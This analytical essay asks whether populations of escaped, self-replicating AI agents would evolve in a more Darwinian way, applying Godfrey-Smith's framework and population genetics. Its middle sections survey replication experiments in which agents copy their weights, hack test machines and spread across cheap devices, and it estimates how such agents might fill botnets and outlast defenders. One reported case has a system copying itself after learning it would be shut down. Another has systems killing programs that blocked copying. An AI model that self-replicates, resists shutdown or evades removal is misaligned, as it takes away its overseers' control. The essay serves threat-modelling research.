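# Whether populations of rogue AI agents would become more fully Darwinian over time

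## What makes a population more or less Darwinian

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population whose members differ, pass some of their differences to offspring, and reproduce at unequal rates. Any collection of things that can evolve this way is a Darwinian population. Darwin and later biologists developed the idea for living things, but it doesn't require cells or genes, and philosophers have long asked what else it covers. A possible new case is a population of AI agents that run outside anyone's control and start copies of themselves. An AI agent is a program in which a trained model uses tools to pursue tasks. The copies would probably differ, and some would spread faster than others, so they might well count as a Darwinian population in a minimal sense. How much selection could then change them depends on features that vary widely even among living populations.

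### Lewontin's three conditions

Most discussions start from conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970 and later rewrote. In the later version, members of the population vary, different variants leave different numbers of offspring, and the variation is partly heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The 1970 version was stricter, requiring that fitness itself, the tendency to reproduce, pass from parent to offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that this is unnecessary. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if tall and short individuals reproduce equally from then on.

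Nothing in the list requires exact copying. Height can evolve even if no two individuals are the same height, as long as tall parents tend to have tall children. The variation does not have to arise at random either. Godfrey-Smith deliberately leaves randomness out, because selection can still act on changes that tend in a useful direction, though selection may then explain less of the outcome.

Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that selection will produce anything complex, though. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of the book of the same name, the philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the example of the cells in a worker ant. The cells divide, and their daughter cells resemble them. DNA copying errors make some cells differ from others, and a few of these errors affect how readily a cell divides. All three conditions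 hold, so selection can operate inside the ant. But workers seldom breed, and whatever a line of cells gains by dividing faster ends when the ant dies, so no complex new structure evolves.

The list also leaves out cases that plainly belong. Godfrey-Smith's example has two types of cell, A and B, and every cell of either type splits into two. Type A splits after one day and type B after two. Each cell has exactly two offspring, so no variant leaves more than another, yet A takes over. Biologists handle such cases by working out the factor λ by which each type multiplies per day, from the equation

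1 = Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x)

in which l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. For A the equation reduces to 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2. For B it reduces to 1 = 2/λ², so λ is about 1.41. From an equal start, A has multiplied 1,024 times after ten days and B only 32 times, and A makes up 97 percent of the population. Speed can therefore matter as much as number of offspring, which is worth remembering for anything that copies itself as quickly as software does. If no new types appear, the process then stops with a population of A cells that are no better built than the first one.

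### Eight parameters

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaced the yes-or-no list with a graded one. The book treats each relevant feature of a population as a dimension, with an imagined score from zero to one, and each population as a point in the resulting space. A paradigm Darwinian population scores high on these dimensions, and selection can build complex adaptations in it. A marginal Darwinian population meets or nearly meets the minimal conditions, but scores low on features that let selection build such adaptations.

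Among the A and B cells, selection explains why A became common but not how A arose. In a paradigm population, selection also helps explain how new traits arise. Each small improvement spreads, and once many individuals carry it, a further improvement that builds on it is much more likely to appear in one of them.

Five of the parameters describe the population as a whole. The other three, B, G and I, apply when each member is itself a collection of smaller things that reproduce, as an animal is a collection of cells. A fitness landscape, mentioned below, is an imaginary map on which each position represents a combination of traits and the height represents reproductive success.

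| Parameter | A high score means that | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity of heredity | offspring closely resemble their parents | A dividing bacterium passes on a nearly exact copy of its DNA. |
| V, abundance of variation | members differ in many respects | Apple seedlings differ from one another, whereas all Red Delicious trees come by cuttings from one tree in Iowa, so their V is low. |
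| α, reproductive competition | one member's reproductive success reduces another's | A forest tree competes with its neighbours and hardly at all with a tree a kilometre away. |
| C, continuity of the fitness landscape | a small change in a trait makes a small difference to success | Slightly sharper sight gives an animal a slight advantage, so eyes can improve by steps. |
| S, dependence of success on intrinsic traits | success follows from what a member is like, and little from where it happens to be | Lightning kills one of two near-identical animals and the other has a large family; here S is low. |
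| B, bottleneck | each new collective starts from very few parts, ideally one | A human starts as a single fertilised egg, whereas a buffalo herd merely splits. |
| G, reproductive specialization | only some parts reproduce on behalf of the whole | A queen lays the eggs for an ant colony. |
| I, integration | the parts depend on one another and work as a unit | An animal's organs cannot live apart, whereas slime mould cells live alone while food lasts. |

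Populations in the paradigm corner need copying that is highly accurate but not perfect. Suppose an adaptation depends on 100 inherited parts, and its owner leaves two offspring for every one that a rival leaves. If each part has a 99 percent chance of reaching the offspring unchanged, all 100 arrive intact only 37 percent of the time. The owner then leaves an average of 0.73 fully working copies against the rival's one, and the adaptation dwindles although selection favours it. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, in which copying errors destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. At 99.9 percent per part, the average rises to 1.8 and the adaptation spreads. With perfect copying, no new variants arise by error, so unless they come from another source, selection can act only on the variety present at the start and stops when that runs out.

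Living things copy their DNA extremely accurately, but with enough errors to provide a small but steady supply of new variation. Godfrey-Smith uses a rate for complex cells of about three single-letter copying errors for every ten billion letters of DNA. A human cell holds about six billion letters, so each division introduces roughly two new errors. Two cells in one body whose common ancestor lies 40 divisions back should differ at about 144 places, most of them in DNA that does not code for proteins.

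Philosophers disagree over what high fidelity requires. In the 2011 reviews, Sterelny defends a view that goes back to George Williams and Richard Dawkins, that rich evolution depends on high fidelity and every feasible form of high fidelity depends, directly or indirectly, on replication, the copying of a template. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is an imaginary creature that digests its genes once it has grown up and rebuilds them from its proteins before it breeds. Sterelny answers that the chemistry would probably never work, and that evolutionary theory should focus on systems that could exist. The dispute matters less for software, since computers routinely copy files digit by digit, but it still matters for whatever an agent passes on by summarizing or describing it.

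High fidelity does not help if C or S is low. When C is low, the landscape is rugged and near neighbours differ wildly in success, so a population gets stuck on a mediocre arrangement because every route to a better one leads through something worse. When S is low, success has little to do with what a member is like. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of animals that do well only because they were born in a good spot, and whose young grow up nearby. Location is then heritable and affects reproduction, so Lewontin's conditions hold, but the population can only move toward the good spots.

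Sterelny doubts that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic traits falls in the right place. A beaver's dam is outside the beaver, yet dams must have evolved by long selection, because beavers with better dams left more young. On this view, the relevant distinction is whether an animal makes and maintains its favourable circumstances or merely finds itself in them. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, and it also applies to AI agents. An agent that somebody left running on a well-funded account is like an animal born in a good spot, while one that can reliably open and pay for new accounts is more like the beaver.

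HIV is a clear paradigm case. Virus particles vary and reliably pass on small variations, and the virus evolves fast enough to cause problems for medicine. Yet a particle contributes no matter to its offspring and cannot reproduce alone, because the infected cell makes every part of the next generation. Godfrey-Smith calls entities that reproduce this way scaffolded reproducers. In reply to the biologist David Queller, one of the 2011 reviewers, Godfrey-Smith explained that reliance on outside machinery makes reproduction fragile but does not make evolution marginal while the machinery is present.

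Prions rank much lower. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind take on its shape. The "parent" determines only the fold of the "offspring", not its existence or chemical sequence, so Godfrey-Smith regards this as a very dubious case of reproduction. A buffalo herd that grows and then splits is also marginal, because it has no bottleneck and little integration, and the whole event can be described as buffalo having calves and then walking off in two directions. Strawberry plants fall between these cases and HIV. They send out runners that grow into new plants, which botanists may count as offspring or as more of the same plant. Either way, selection can act on the new plants if they vary, differ in how many runners they send out, and pass on these differences.

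### Losing Darwinian character

A population can move within this space, and the best-studied move is away from the paradigm corner. The single-celled ancestors of animals competed with one another as bacteria do now. Their descendants, the cells in an animal's body, still divide, vary and inherit, but they have lost most of their capacity to evolve. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss de-Darwinization.

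The reproduction parameters explain how this happens. Each body starts from a single cell, so its cells begin almost identical, which lowers V among them. Early in an animal's development a few cells become the germ line, which produces eggs or sperm, and from then on a skin cell leaves no descendants beyond the body however well it divides. Its chance of leaving such descendants depends on its position, so S is low. The cells also compete less than their free-living ancestors did, unless some turn cancerous. The same change is weaker in an oak, which sets aside no germ line early in life, so a mutation at the growing tip of a branch can reach that branch's acorns.

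As the cells moved away from the paradigm corner, the bodies moved toward it. Abrantes, in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, describes these movements as opposite trajectories through one space. He asks whether human groups with distinct cultures might have gone partway along the same trajectory as bodies, with conformity and the punishment of cheats suppressing variation inside each group. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, counts the ant colony alongside the many-celled organism among the new kinds of individual that evolution has produced. A claim that something has become "more Darwinian" therefore has to specify whether it is about groups or their members, because a change that makes groups better units of selection may make their members worse ones.

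Concentrated power can have a similar effect without any bodies forming. In the 2011 reviews, Dennett discusses Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that ideas and customs behave less like a Darwinian population as a society becomes more structured and its power relations more unequal. Whether a custom spreads then depends more on who backs it than on the custom itself.

### Competition, and the problem of measurement

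The parameter α also helps to settle which individuals belong to one population. Queller puts this in terms of replacement, so that two lineages are not in the same population if one could never displace the other. Sterelny objects that a forest does not divide so neatly. Each tree competes with its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, so a chain of competition links trees that have no effect on one another.

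In *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (online 2022), Matthewson defends reproductive competition as a core attribute of populations that undergo paradigmatic natural selection, but argues that it is not enough on its own. Wheat and weeds compete for the same soil, and more weeds mean less wheat, yet we would not trace the evolution of a single wheat-and-weed population. Matthewson therefore adds elements of exchangeability, a concept the geneticist Alan Templeton applied to organisms that can take one another's place, either by exchanging genes or by filling the same ecological role. Two AI agents bidding for the same rented processors would compete as wheat and weeds do, but to count as members of one population in the fuller sense, they would also have to be able to take each other's place.

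Critics also object to the list of parameters itself, which Godfrey-Smith admits is "obviously incomplete". Dennett would add at least two dimensions, one of them running from things that succeed by making copies to things that succeed by lasting. O'Connor (2012), in a review also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, questions how the parameters can be measured. An organism has many traits, and each may pass to offspring with a different fidelity, so it is unclear how to give H a single value. C raises the same difficulty. One population might have a moderately smooth fitness landscape throughout, and another might have one that is half flat and half jagged. An average could give both the same score, although they would evolve quite differently.

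Godfrey-Smith responds by giving up precision, using only scores of high, intermediate and low if necessary, and calling the space a heuristic device. O'Connor finds this insufficient because neither of those two landscapes is obviously the "high" one. Adding a dimension for every such difference would spoil the simplicity that makes the space useful. O'Connor prefers to keep the scheme and be careful about what we use it for, which is reasonable. This rules out treating a population's position as a measured quantity, but we can often still answer the narrower question of whether a particular trait now passes to offspring more faithfully than it used to.

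### Rogue AI populations

That narrower question suits AI agents because they have parts that can be copied separately. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The harness is the program that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop so that it can act. Many agents also keep a memory file of text that they write, later read back and can pass to a copy. A replica is a new running agent that an existing agent starts, with whatever weights, harness and memory it receives. A rogue AI population consists of running copies of AI agents that persist and make further copies without permission from any developer or operator.

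What a replica inherits depends on how its parent makes it, as it does in grapevines. Growers have propagated Pinot meunier, a champagne grape, by cuttings for hundreds of years. Godfrey-Smith explains that the mutation behind its distinctive character is in the outer of three cell layers, while pollen and ovules come from the middle one, so a cutting preserves the mutation but a seed would lose it. Similarly, if an agent sent only its weights to a new machine, the replica would lack everything its parent had written down, unless the parent also sent its whole working directory. Copying fidelity, the probability that a replica has the same version of a given trait as its parent, can therefore be near one for the weights and far lower for the memory.

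It is also unclear at the outset what the reproducing individual is. Some ants live in the hollow thorns of acacia trees and guard the trees, but ants descend from ants and acacias from acacias, and an ant-acacia pair produces another such pair only by accident. An agent might be similar if its replicas take their weights from a public download, their harness from someone else's code and their memory from another agent. Godfrey-Smith allows that such partners can fuse over time, as the ancestors of the complex cell did. If agents came to pass on weights, harness and memory together, the whole agent would become the thing that reproduces.

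A rogue AI population could in principle become more or less Darwinian over time. Replicas that copy themselves by a standard routine, inherit their parent's memory and keep to distinct lines of descent might out-reproduce the rest, which would shift the population toward the paradigm corner of this space. The population could also become less Darwinian if one coordinating agent decided which replicas to start and stop, much as a body limits which of its cells reproduce, or if agents redesigned themselves so deliberately that selection had little effect. Which of these is likelier depends partly on where in the space the population starts.

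## Where a population of escaped AI agents would start

The best evidence about a first generation of escaped agents comes from tests in which researchers ask AI models to copy themselves, or to do some of the steps involved. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in 2024 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes AI agents that copy themselves and persist outside human control. Tests at the time covered only parts of the copying process, and models failed at several of them. Researchers have since watched agents make complete working copies, though always in settings that left out some real-world difficulties.

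### From single steps to whole copies

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tries to cover everything an agent would need to do to replicate on its own. The agent would have to obtain its own weights, install itself on new computers, find the money or computing power to run there, and keep those computers without coming back under human control. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in 9 groups. That is a low standard, since a model can meet it by succeeding in only 7 percent of its attempts, but an agent that can retry easily may not need to do better.

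Models did well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the kind of identity check banks make, and struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past realistic defences around model weights. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Some scores may have been too low, because models sometimes reported finishing a task they had not begun, or refused to go on once they noticed that the setting was a simulation. AISI also cautioned that a model probably needs to be able to do every part of the process to replicate, but might still fail to put the parts together.

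Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole replication sequence in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They paired each of 32 models with the same harness and gave each system ten trials. A trial succeeded only if the system copied its code and weights and started a separate copy that had the same functions and could run without the original. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

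These models were weaker than the models that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested shortly before and judged to be far from replicating. Much of the difference in results probably comes from what each test required. Pan and colleagues told their systems to replicate and gave them a target machine they could already reach, inside software containers on one server. Nobody checked the agents' identity, charged them rent or tried to remove them.

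The kind of population that could exist depends partly on whether the agents run on open-weight or closed models. Pan and colleagues mainly used open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. An agent that relies on a closed model reaches it over the internet, so its copies stop working when the developer shuts off the server. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, showed that agents could break into other machines on a test network and copy the weights and harness onto them, and that the replicas could make further copies.

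### Small models on cheap devices

Large models need powerful machines, which are fairly few and often closely monitored. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could spread across household devices instead. Both work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They reported three main results in October 2026.

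In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. An agent can use that many on one modest programming task.

The third test came closest to actual spreading. Zhou and Freeman put an agent on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and were cut off from the outside world, and told it to reach the others. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence.

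Zhou and Freeman simplified this test a good deal. The machines required no login, so the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also notes that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, on each machine. It was therefore not copying itself, and the copying would have stopped if somebody had switched off the separate server.

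GLM-5.2 got a working model running on one machine after another without human help. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, thought the whole exercise was "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents and that the agents had explicit instructions to spread (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). His objection doesn't refute the result, but it is a fair warning against treating the test as a small outbreak. Zhou and Freeman largely concede the point, saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

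Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in order. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap. Leading models and two of the larger open-weight ones could write code for their own replication, but the small models the researchers ran locally could not. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

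The first generation would probably consist of many copies of one open-weight model in one harness. It might run on a modest number of powerful servers or, if small models catch up, on a large number of weak devices. Someone would probably have started it on purpose. The main tests all gave agents the goal of spreading, although Pan and colleagues saw cases in which a system copied itself elsewhere without explicit instructions after noticing, during another task, that people meant to shut it down. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents than about agents escaping control. Agents are not a rogue population as long as criminals decide what to copy, but they would become one if the copies carried on after their operators lost control or interest.

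### Copying is not yet evolution

These experiments show reproduction, but not the inherited differences in success that Lewontin's conditions also require. Pan and colleagues reset the environment before every trial, so no replica's descendants could outnumber another's. In Anthropic's test, one agent had seven machines to fill, which takes only three rounds of doubling, and the same model directed every copy.

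Selection could act on the differences Pan and colleagues found between models. The largest model succeeded at replicating seven times as often as the 14-billion-parameter one, and a replica keeps its parent's weights. If both escaped into a world with plenty of large machines and tried to replicate equally often, the larger model would come to dominate the population. But as with the fast- and slow-dividing cells in Godfrey-Smith's example, selection would only change how common each type was. People would have built all the types, and no new one would appear.

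The outcome could also reverse on small machines. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home. A better 4-billion-parameter version was ready but never ran, because it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had only 3 free. In a population confined to such machines, selection would favour the worse model.

Zhou and Freeman came closer to inheritance in a separate experiment, in which a 9-billion-parameter model tried to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. When an instance got stuck, a fresh one took over with the notes its predecessors had written. The first generation succeeded 45 percent of the time, while later generations, up to the sixth, succeeded 61 to 84 percent of the time with the same weights. Advice from a far stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, apparently because the small model could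 not formulate useful questions.

量子位 calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. "Lamarckian inheritance" would be more accurate. Each generation received notes from the one before, but no competing lines multiplied faster or slower because of their notes. The improvement came from accumulated experience.

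Selection could also play a part, though. Suppose two equally large lines of agents each make one attempt at a copy per round, and the only obstacle is getting the model to run. A line with good notes that succeeds 84 percent of the time would multiply by 1.84 each round, while a line without notes that succeeds 45 percent of the time would multiply by 1.45. After ten rounds, the line with notes would be about eleven times as large. Nobody has run that experiment with escaped or even simulated agents, and in reality an agent would also have to find machines and avoid removal.

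### Scoring a first generation

The scores below are judgments based on these tests, since nobody has measured any of the eight parameters for such a population. They assume that all the agents descend from one escape. In the middle column, the thing that reproduces is the weights, and in the right-hand column it is the whole agent.

| Parameter | Weights alone | Whole agent (weights, harness and memory file) |
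|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity of heredity | High. Computers copy files digit for digit. | Intermediate. Weights and harness copy exactly, but a parent may pass on its memory in full, in summary or not at all. |
| V, abundance of variation | Near zero. Every replica has the same file. | Low to intermediate. Agents soon write different notes, though many will concern one machine only. |
| α, reproductive competition | Low. Unclaimed machines remain, so one copy's success costs another little. | Low at first, for the same reason. |
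| C, continuity of the fitness landscape | Low. Weaker models hardly ever finish a copy, so small improvements in them bring almost no extra offspring. | Intermediate. Better notes can raise success by degrees, but one faulty line can stop a harness from working. |
| S, dependence of success on intrinsic traits | Low. Identical files can differ in success only through their hosts and luck. | Low to intermediate. Useful notes help, but the host still matters more. |
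| B, bottleneck | Not applicable. The numbers in the file do not reproduce separately. | Intermediate. A replica starts with one copy of each part, but the parts may come from different sources. |
| G, reproductive specialization | Not applicable. No part of the file could reproduce for the rest. | Low. All three parts go into a replica, and none reproduces on behalf of the others. |
| I, integration | Not applicable. The file is not a group of reproducers that could work together. | Intermediate. The parts need one another to act, but each can also work with substitutes. |

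A high H means little in the middle column, because when all agents have the same file, a replica is no more like its parent than like any other agent. Zhou and Freeman add that an agent could download its weights again from a public site. The replica would then get the standard file and would not inherit any changes in the parent's weights.

Weights can still change in one ordinary way, when people store a model's numbers at lower precision to fit it onto a small machine. Saxton did this to get the 1-billion-parameter model down to 768 megabytes. An agent that compressed its own weights would pass the coarser version to all its descendants, and they could not recover the lost detail without fetching the original. This would raise V a little, mostly by producing smaller and less able versions that fit on more machines.

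Competition might not stay weak for long. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that Anthropic's researchers expect each copy to take a day or more, and compares such a network with Kimwolf, a collection of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes. At 15 boxes per agent, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 agents, with roughly the computing power of 40 high-end data-centre chips. A single agent would need 17 doublings to reach that number, which would take 51 days if the population doubled every three days. The boxes would go from a quarter full to full in the last six days. The estimate of 133,000 agents is probably too high, because few homes have 15 such boxes on one network, but a smaller supply would fill sooner. Pan and colleagues saw systems shut down other programs that got in the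 way of copying, which gives some idea of how agents might behave on a crowded machine.

At first, a replica's success would depend mainly on where it landed. Internet providers could notice large files moving between household devices that do not normally communicate, and cut those devices off. Since each copy would take a day or more, an agent whose provider acts within hours would leave no descendants, while an identical agent on a forgotten computer might leave dozens. Replicas would also often land on the same network as their parents, so a line of descent could keep the advantage of a good location without its agents becoming any better at spreading, as in Godfrey-Smith's example of animals born in a good spot. If defenders removed agents so quickly that each made fewer than one copy on average, the population would die out before it could evolve much.

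The result on nine types of hardware suggests a somewhat higher S. Ordinary malware depends on finding the systems its authors planned for, but an agent that can adapt to eight of nine types of machine depends less on chance. But this ability raises S only if agents differ in it. In a population with identical weights, the differences would have to come from the harness and the notes.

C scores low in the weights column because Pan and colleagues saw no successful copies from models below a certain score on a general test of ability, even though they found that success rose with size. This may be partly because the chances of passing each step multiply. They divide a copy into four milestones, and an agent that passes each one 40 percent of the time completes all four in fewer than 3 percent of attempts, so ten trials would most likely show no success. At 80 percent per milestone, it completes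 all four in 41 percent of attempts, and at 95 percent, in 81 percent. The curve is smooth but almost flat at the bottom, where selection would have little to act on. An agent already as capable as GLM-5.2 would start higher up, where small gains at any one step produce noticeably more copies.

The weights alone form a very marginal Darwinian population. They are copied very accurately, but there is almost no variation among them to select. Whole agents are a more promising unit, because they vary somewhat from the start and their notes can affect how many copies they leave. But they form a more Darwinian population only if parents pass their memory on to their copies.

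The post *personality self replicators* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a model plus text files of about 50 kilobytes that define the individual agent. Those files are some 15,000 times smaller than Saxton's compressed model. An agent that copied only its text could reproduce in moments instead of days, and V could be high from the first generation because text is easy to rewrite. But if the model runs on a developer's servers, the developer could stop every copy by closing the accounts.

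## What theory says about changes in fidelity, variation and descent

An agent's useful notes can shape later generations only if its replicas receive them. Population geneticists have worked out how accurate copying must be for an advantage to spread, and whether selection would improve that accuracy. Their models are about genes, but the math applies to anything passed from parent to offspring.

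### When a useful trait spreads

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents carry a note on how to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Each agent without the note leaves one replica, and each carrier leaves 1.5 on average, so the new generation has 1,050 agents, 150 of them descended from carriers. If 60 percent of those 150 receive the note, 90 agents have it, and the carriers' share falls from 10 percent to 8.6 percent even though carriers left more replicas per agent. If 90 percent receive it, 135 agents have it, and the share rises to 12.9 percent.

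In general, let p be the carriers' share, σ the number of replicas a carrier leaves for every one that a non-carrier leaves, and f the trait's copying fidelity. If non-carriers never acquire the trait, the share in the next generation is

p′ = σfp / (1 + (σ − 1)p)

While carriers are rare, the denominator of this fraction is close to 1, so their share multiplies by about σf each generation. A rare trait therefore spreads only if σf is greater than 1. In the example, σf is 0.9 at the lower fidelity, and the share drops to 2.6 percent after ten generations. At the higher fidelity, σf is 1.35, and the share reaches 54 percent after ten generations. It then levels off near 70 percent, the value given by (σf − 1)/(σ − 1). Most of the other 30 percent descend from carriers whose replicas failed to receive the note.

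*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) applies nearly the same model to viruses and stresses that losing the best type is different from extinction. The threshold depends on how well types replicate relative to one another, whereas extinction depends on absolute numbers. If defenders removed agents so quickly that a non-carrier left only 0.6 replicas on average, a carrier would leave 0.9. At 90 percent fidelity, the carrier would leave 0.81 replicas with the note, which is still more than 0.6, so the note would become steadily more common as the population disappeared.

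They also consider mutants that can turn back into the original type. Even a low rate of reversion removes the sharp threshold, because the original type never vanishes. Agents might regain lost traits far more often than viruses do, since many agents with the same weights could work out the same trick independently or fetch the same instructions from a public site. A note could then be common without being inherited, so finding it in most agents would not show that selection had spread it.

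### How much an agent can pass on

A useful memory file would contain many lines, and each could be copied wrongly. The chemist Manfred Eigen studied the error catastrophe in long genomes in 1971, and biologists now call the mutation rate at which it sets in the error threshold. This threshold is the σf condition applied to a long message. Suppose a 200-line memory file helps only if every line is copied correctly. At 99 percent accuracy per line, only 13 percent of copies are intact (0.99 to the power of 200), so carriers need a 7.5-fold reproductive advantage for the file to persist. At 99.9 percent, 82 percent are intact and a 1.22-fold advantage is enough.

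The table gives the smallest advantage, σ, that lets a file of each length spread.

| Lines that must arrive intact | 99% accuracy per line | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.002 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 | about 540 million | 7.4 | 1.22 |

Cutting the number of essential lines to a tenth helps as much as cutting errors to a tenth. A long file of remarks in which only 20 lines matter can therefore persist despite fairly careless copying. For an agent whose carriers have a 1.5-fold advantage, the limit is about 40 essential lines at 99 percent copying accuracy and about 400 at 99.9 percent.

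Errors also accumulate between one reproduction and the next. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, treats the error threshold as one case of a general balance between the information that selection adds and the information that imperfect transmission destroys. The Price equation separates these two effects. The outcome depends on how often each process happens. Cells in the male germ line copy their DNA many times before selection can act on the resulting offspring, which is probably why fathers in several species pass on more mutations than mothers. An agent that keeps rewriting its own memory accumulates errors in the same way. If each rewrite damages one line in a thousand, a 200-line file rewritten ten times before each replication stays intact about 13 percent of the time, roughly the same as if it were copied once with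 99 percent accuracy per line.

Eigen's threshold created a paradox for the origin of life. Without enzymes that correct errors, only short sequences could survive copying, but a short sequence could not hold the instructions for making such enzymes. Escaped agents wouldn't have this problem when copying files, because every ordinary computer already has a command that copies them exactly and can be run with a single line of text.

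### Why selection favours accurate copying

Accurate copying can spread even if it doesn't increase the number of copies an agent makes. Crother and Murray's *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* (2019) quotes a thought experiment from Paul Braterman's 1986 essay on clay minerals and the origin of life. The members of an imaginary population differ in some useful property, P, and in the accuracy, Q, with which they copy themselves. Selection depends only on P, and members with high P survive. Survivors with low Q have offspring with widely varying P, few of which survive the next round, whereas survivors with high Q have offspring much like themselves. More of those offspring survive, so accurate copiers become common.

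Differences in copying fidelity can have a large effect. Suppose two lines of agents start out equally common, and a useful note gives its carriers in both lines the same 1.5-fold advantage, but one line copies the note with 90 percent fidelity and the other with 60 percent. The accurate line's lead in intact carriers grows 1.5-fold each generation, so after ten generations it has about 58 times as many. Selection can favor accurate copying only if replicas also inherit the way of copying. If each new agent decided afresh whether to copy its parent's notes or summarize them, there would be no accurate line to select.

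Geneticists study how inheritance itself evolves using modifier genes, which don't affect survival or reproduction directly and only change how other genes pass to offspring. A modifier can spread only by being inherited along with genes that selection favours. In 1972, Marcus Feldman found that when a population is near equilibrium, selection favours modifiers that reduce recombination, the reshuffling of genes between chromosomes (Altenberg 2009, *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*). Feldman and Uri Liberman obtained the same kind of result for mutation in 1986. The general rule, called the reduction principle, is that modifiers lowering the mutation rate spread if selection is constant and the population is near the point where selection removes harmful variants as fast as mutation adds them.

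Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman proved the rule for mutation, recombination and migration together in *Unified reduction principle for the evolution*. Their proof holds however closely the modifier is linked to the genes it affects. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, a 2023 review, the lowest possible rate, typically zero, is the only one that no other rate can displace under these conditions.

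Selection for accurate copying is strong in the first example. Once carriers with 90 percent fidelity have settled at 70 percent of the population, the average agent leaves 1.35 replicas, and each carrier leaves 1.35 intact copies, so the carriers' share holds steady. A newcomer with the same note and perfect copying leaves 1.5 intact copies. Its line therefore grows 11 percent a generation relative to the population (1.5/1.35), and its share doubles about every seven generations while it is rare.

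Altenberg found that the rule still allows a modifier to spread while raising the mutation rate of some genes, as long as it lowers the rate of others enough, and that there is no pressure to lower the mutation rate of genes that don't affect fitness. A line of agents might therefore come to copy its harness exactly but its less important notes carelessly.

### What holds organisms back

If selection favours fewer mutations, organisms should have stopped mutating long ago. The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant raised this puzzle in 1937, and his only answer was that "mutations are accidents, and accidents will happen" (quoted in *Modifiers of mutation-selection balance*). Biologists now have two main explanations for why mutation persists.

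Cells spend time and energy checking and repairing DNA, and at some point the benefit of fewer errors no longer makes up for the extra time and energy. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, a 2021 study, lists this burden as one of three sources of selection on mutation rates, along with harmful mutations, which push the rate down, and beneficial ones, which push it up. But greater accuracy doesn't always slow copying. University of Chicago researchers found that mutant versions of a DNA-copying enzyme that made more mistakes also worked more slowly, because the mistakes stalled the copying and correcting them saved time, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists clock a driving factor in the evolution of error correction*.

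The other explanation is genetic drift, the random rise and fall of variants in a finite population. Once copying is very accurate, a further improvement brings such a small advantage that chance overwhelms it. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. If drift sets the limit, mutation rates should be lower in larger populations, where chance matters less. As evidence for this, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) notes that rates per DNA letter per generation are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates.

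Mutation rates vary widely across species, and Lynch (2016) argues from this that most organisms copy DNA less accurately than biochemistry would allow. *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life* reports that biologists have found no cellular feature that selection has refined to a physical limit. Genetic drift does not explain all the variation in mutation rates. De Manuel and colleagues doubt that it accounts for the differences among mammals, and *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* notes that humans have one of the lowest mutation rates per germ-line cell division despite having a far smaller population than bacteria.

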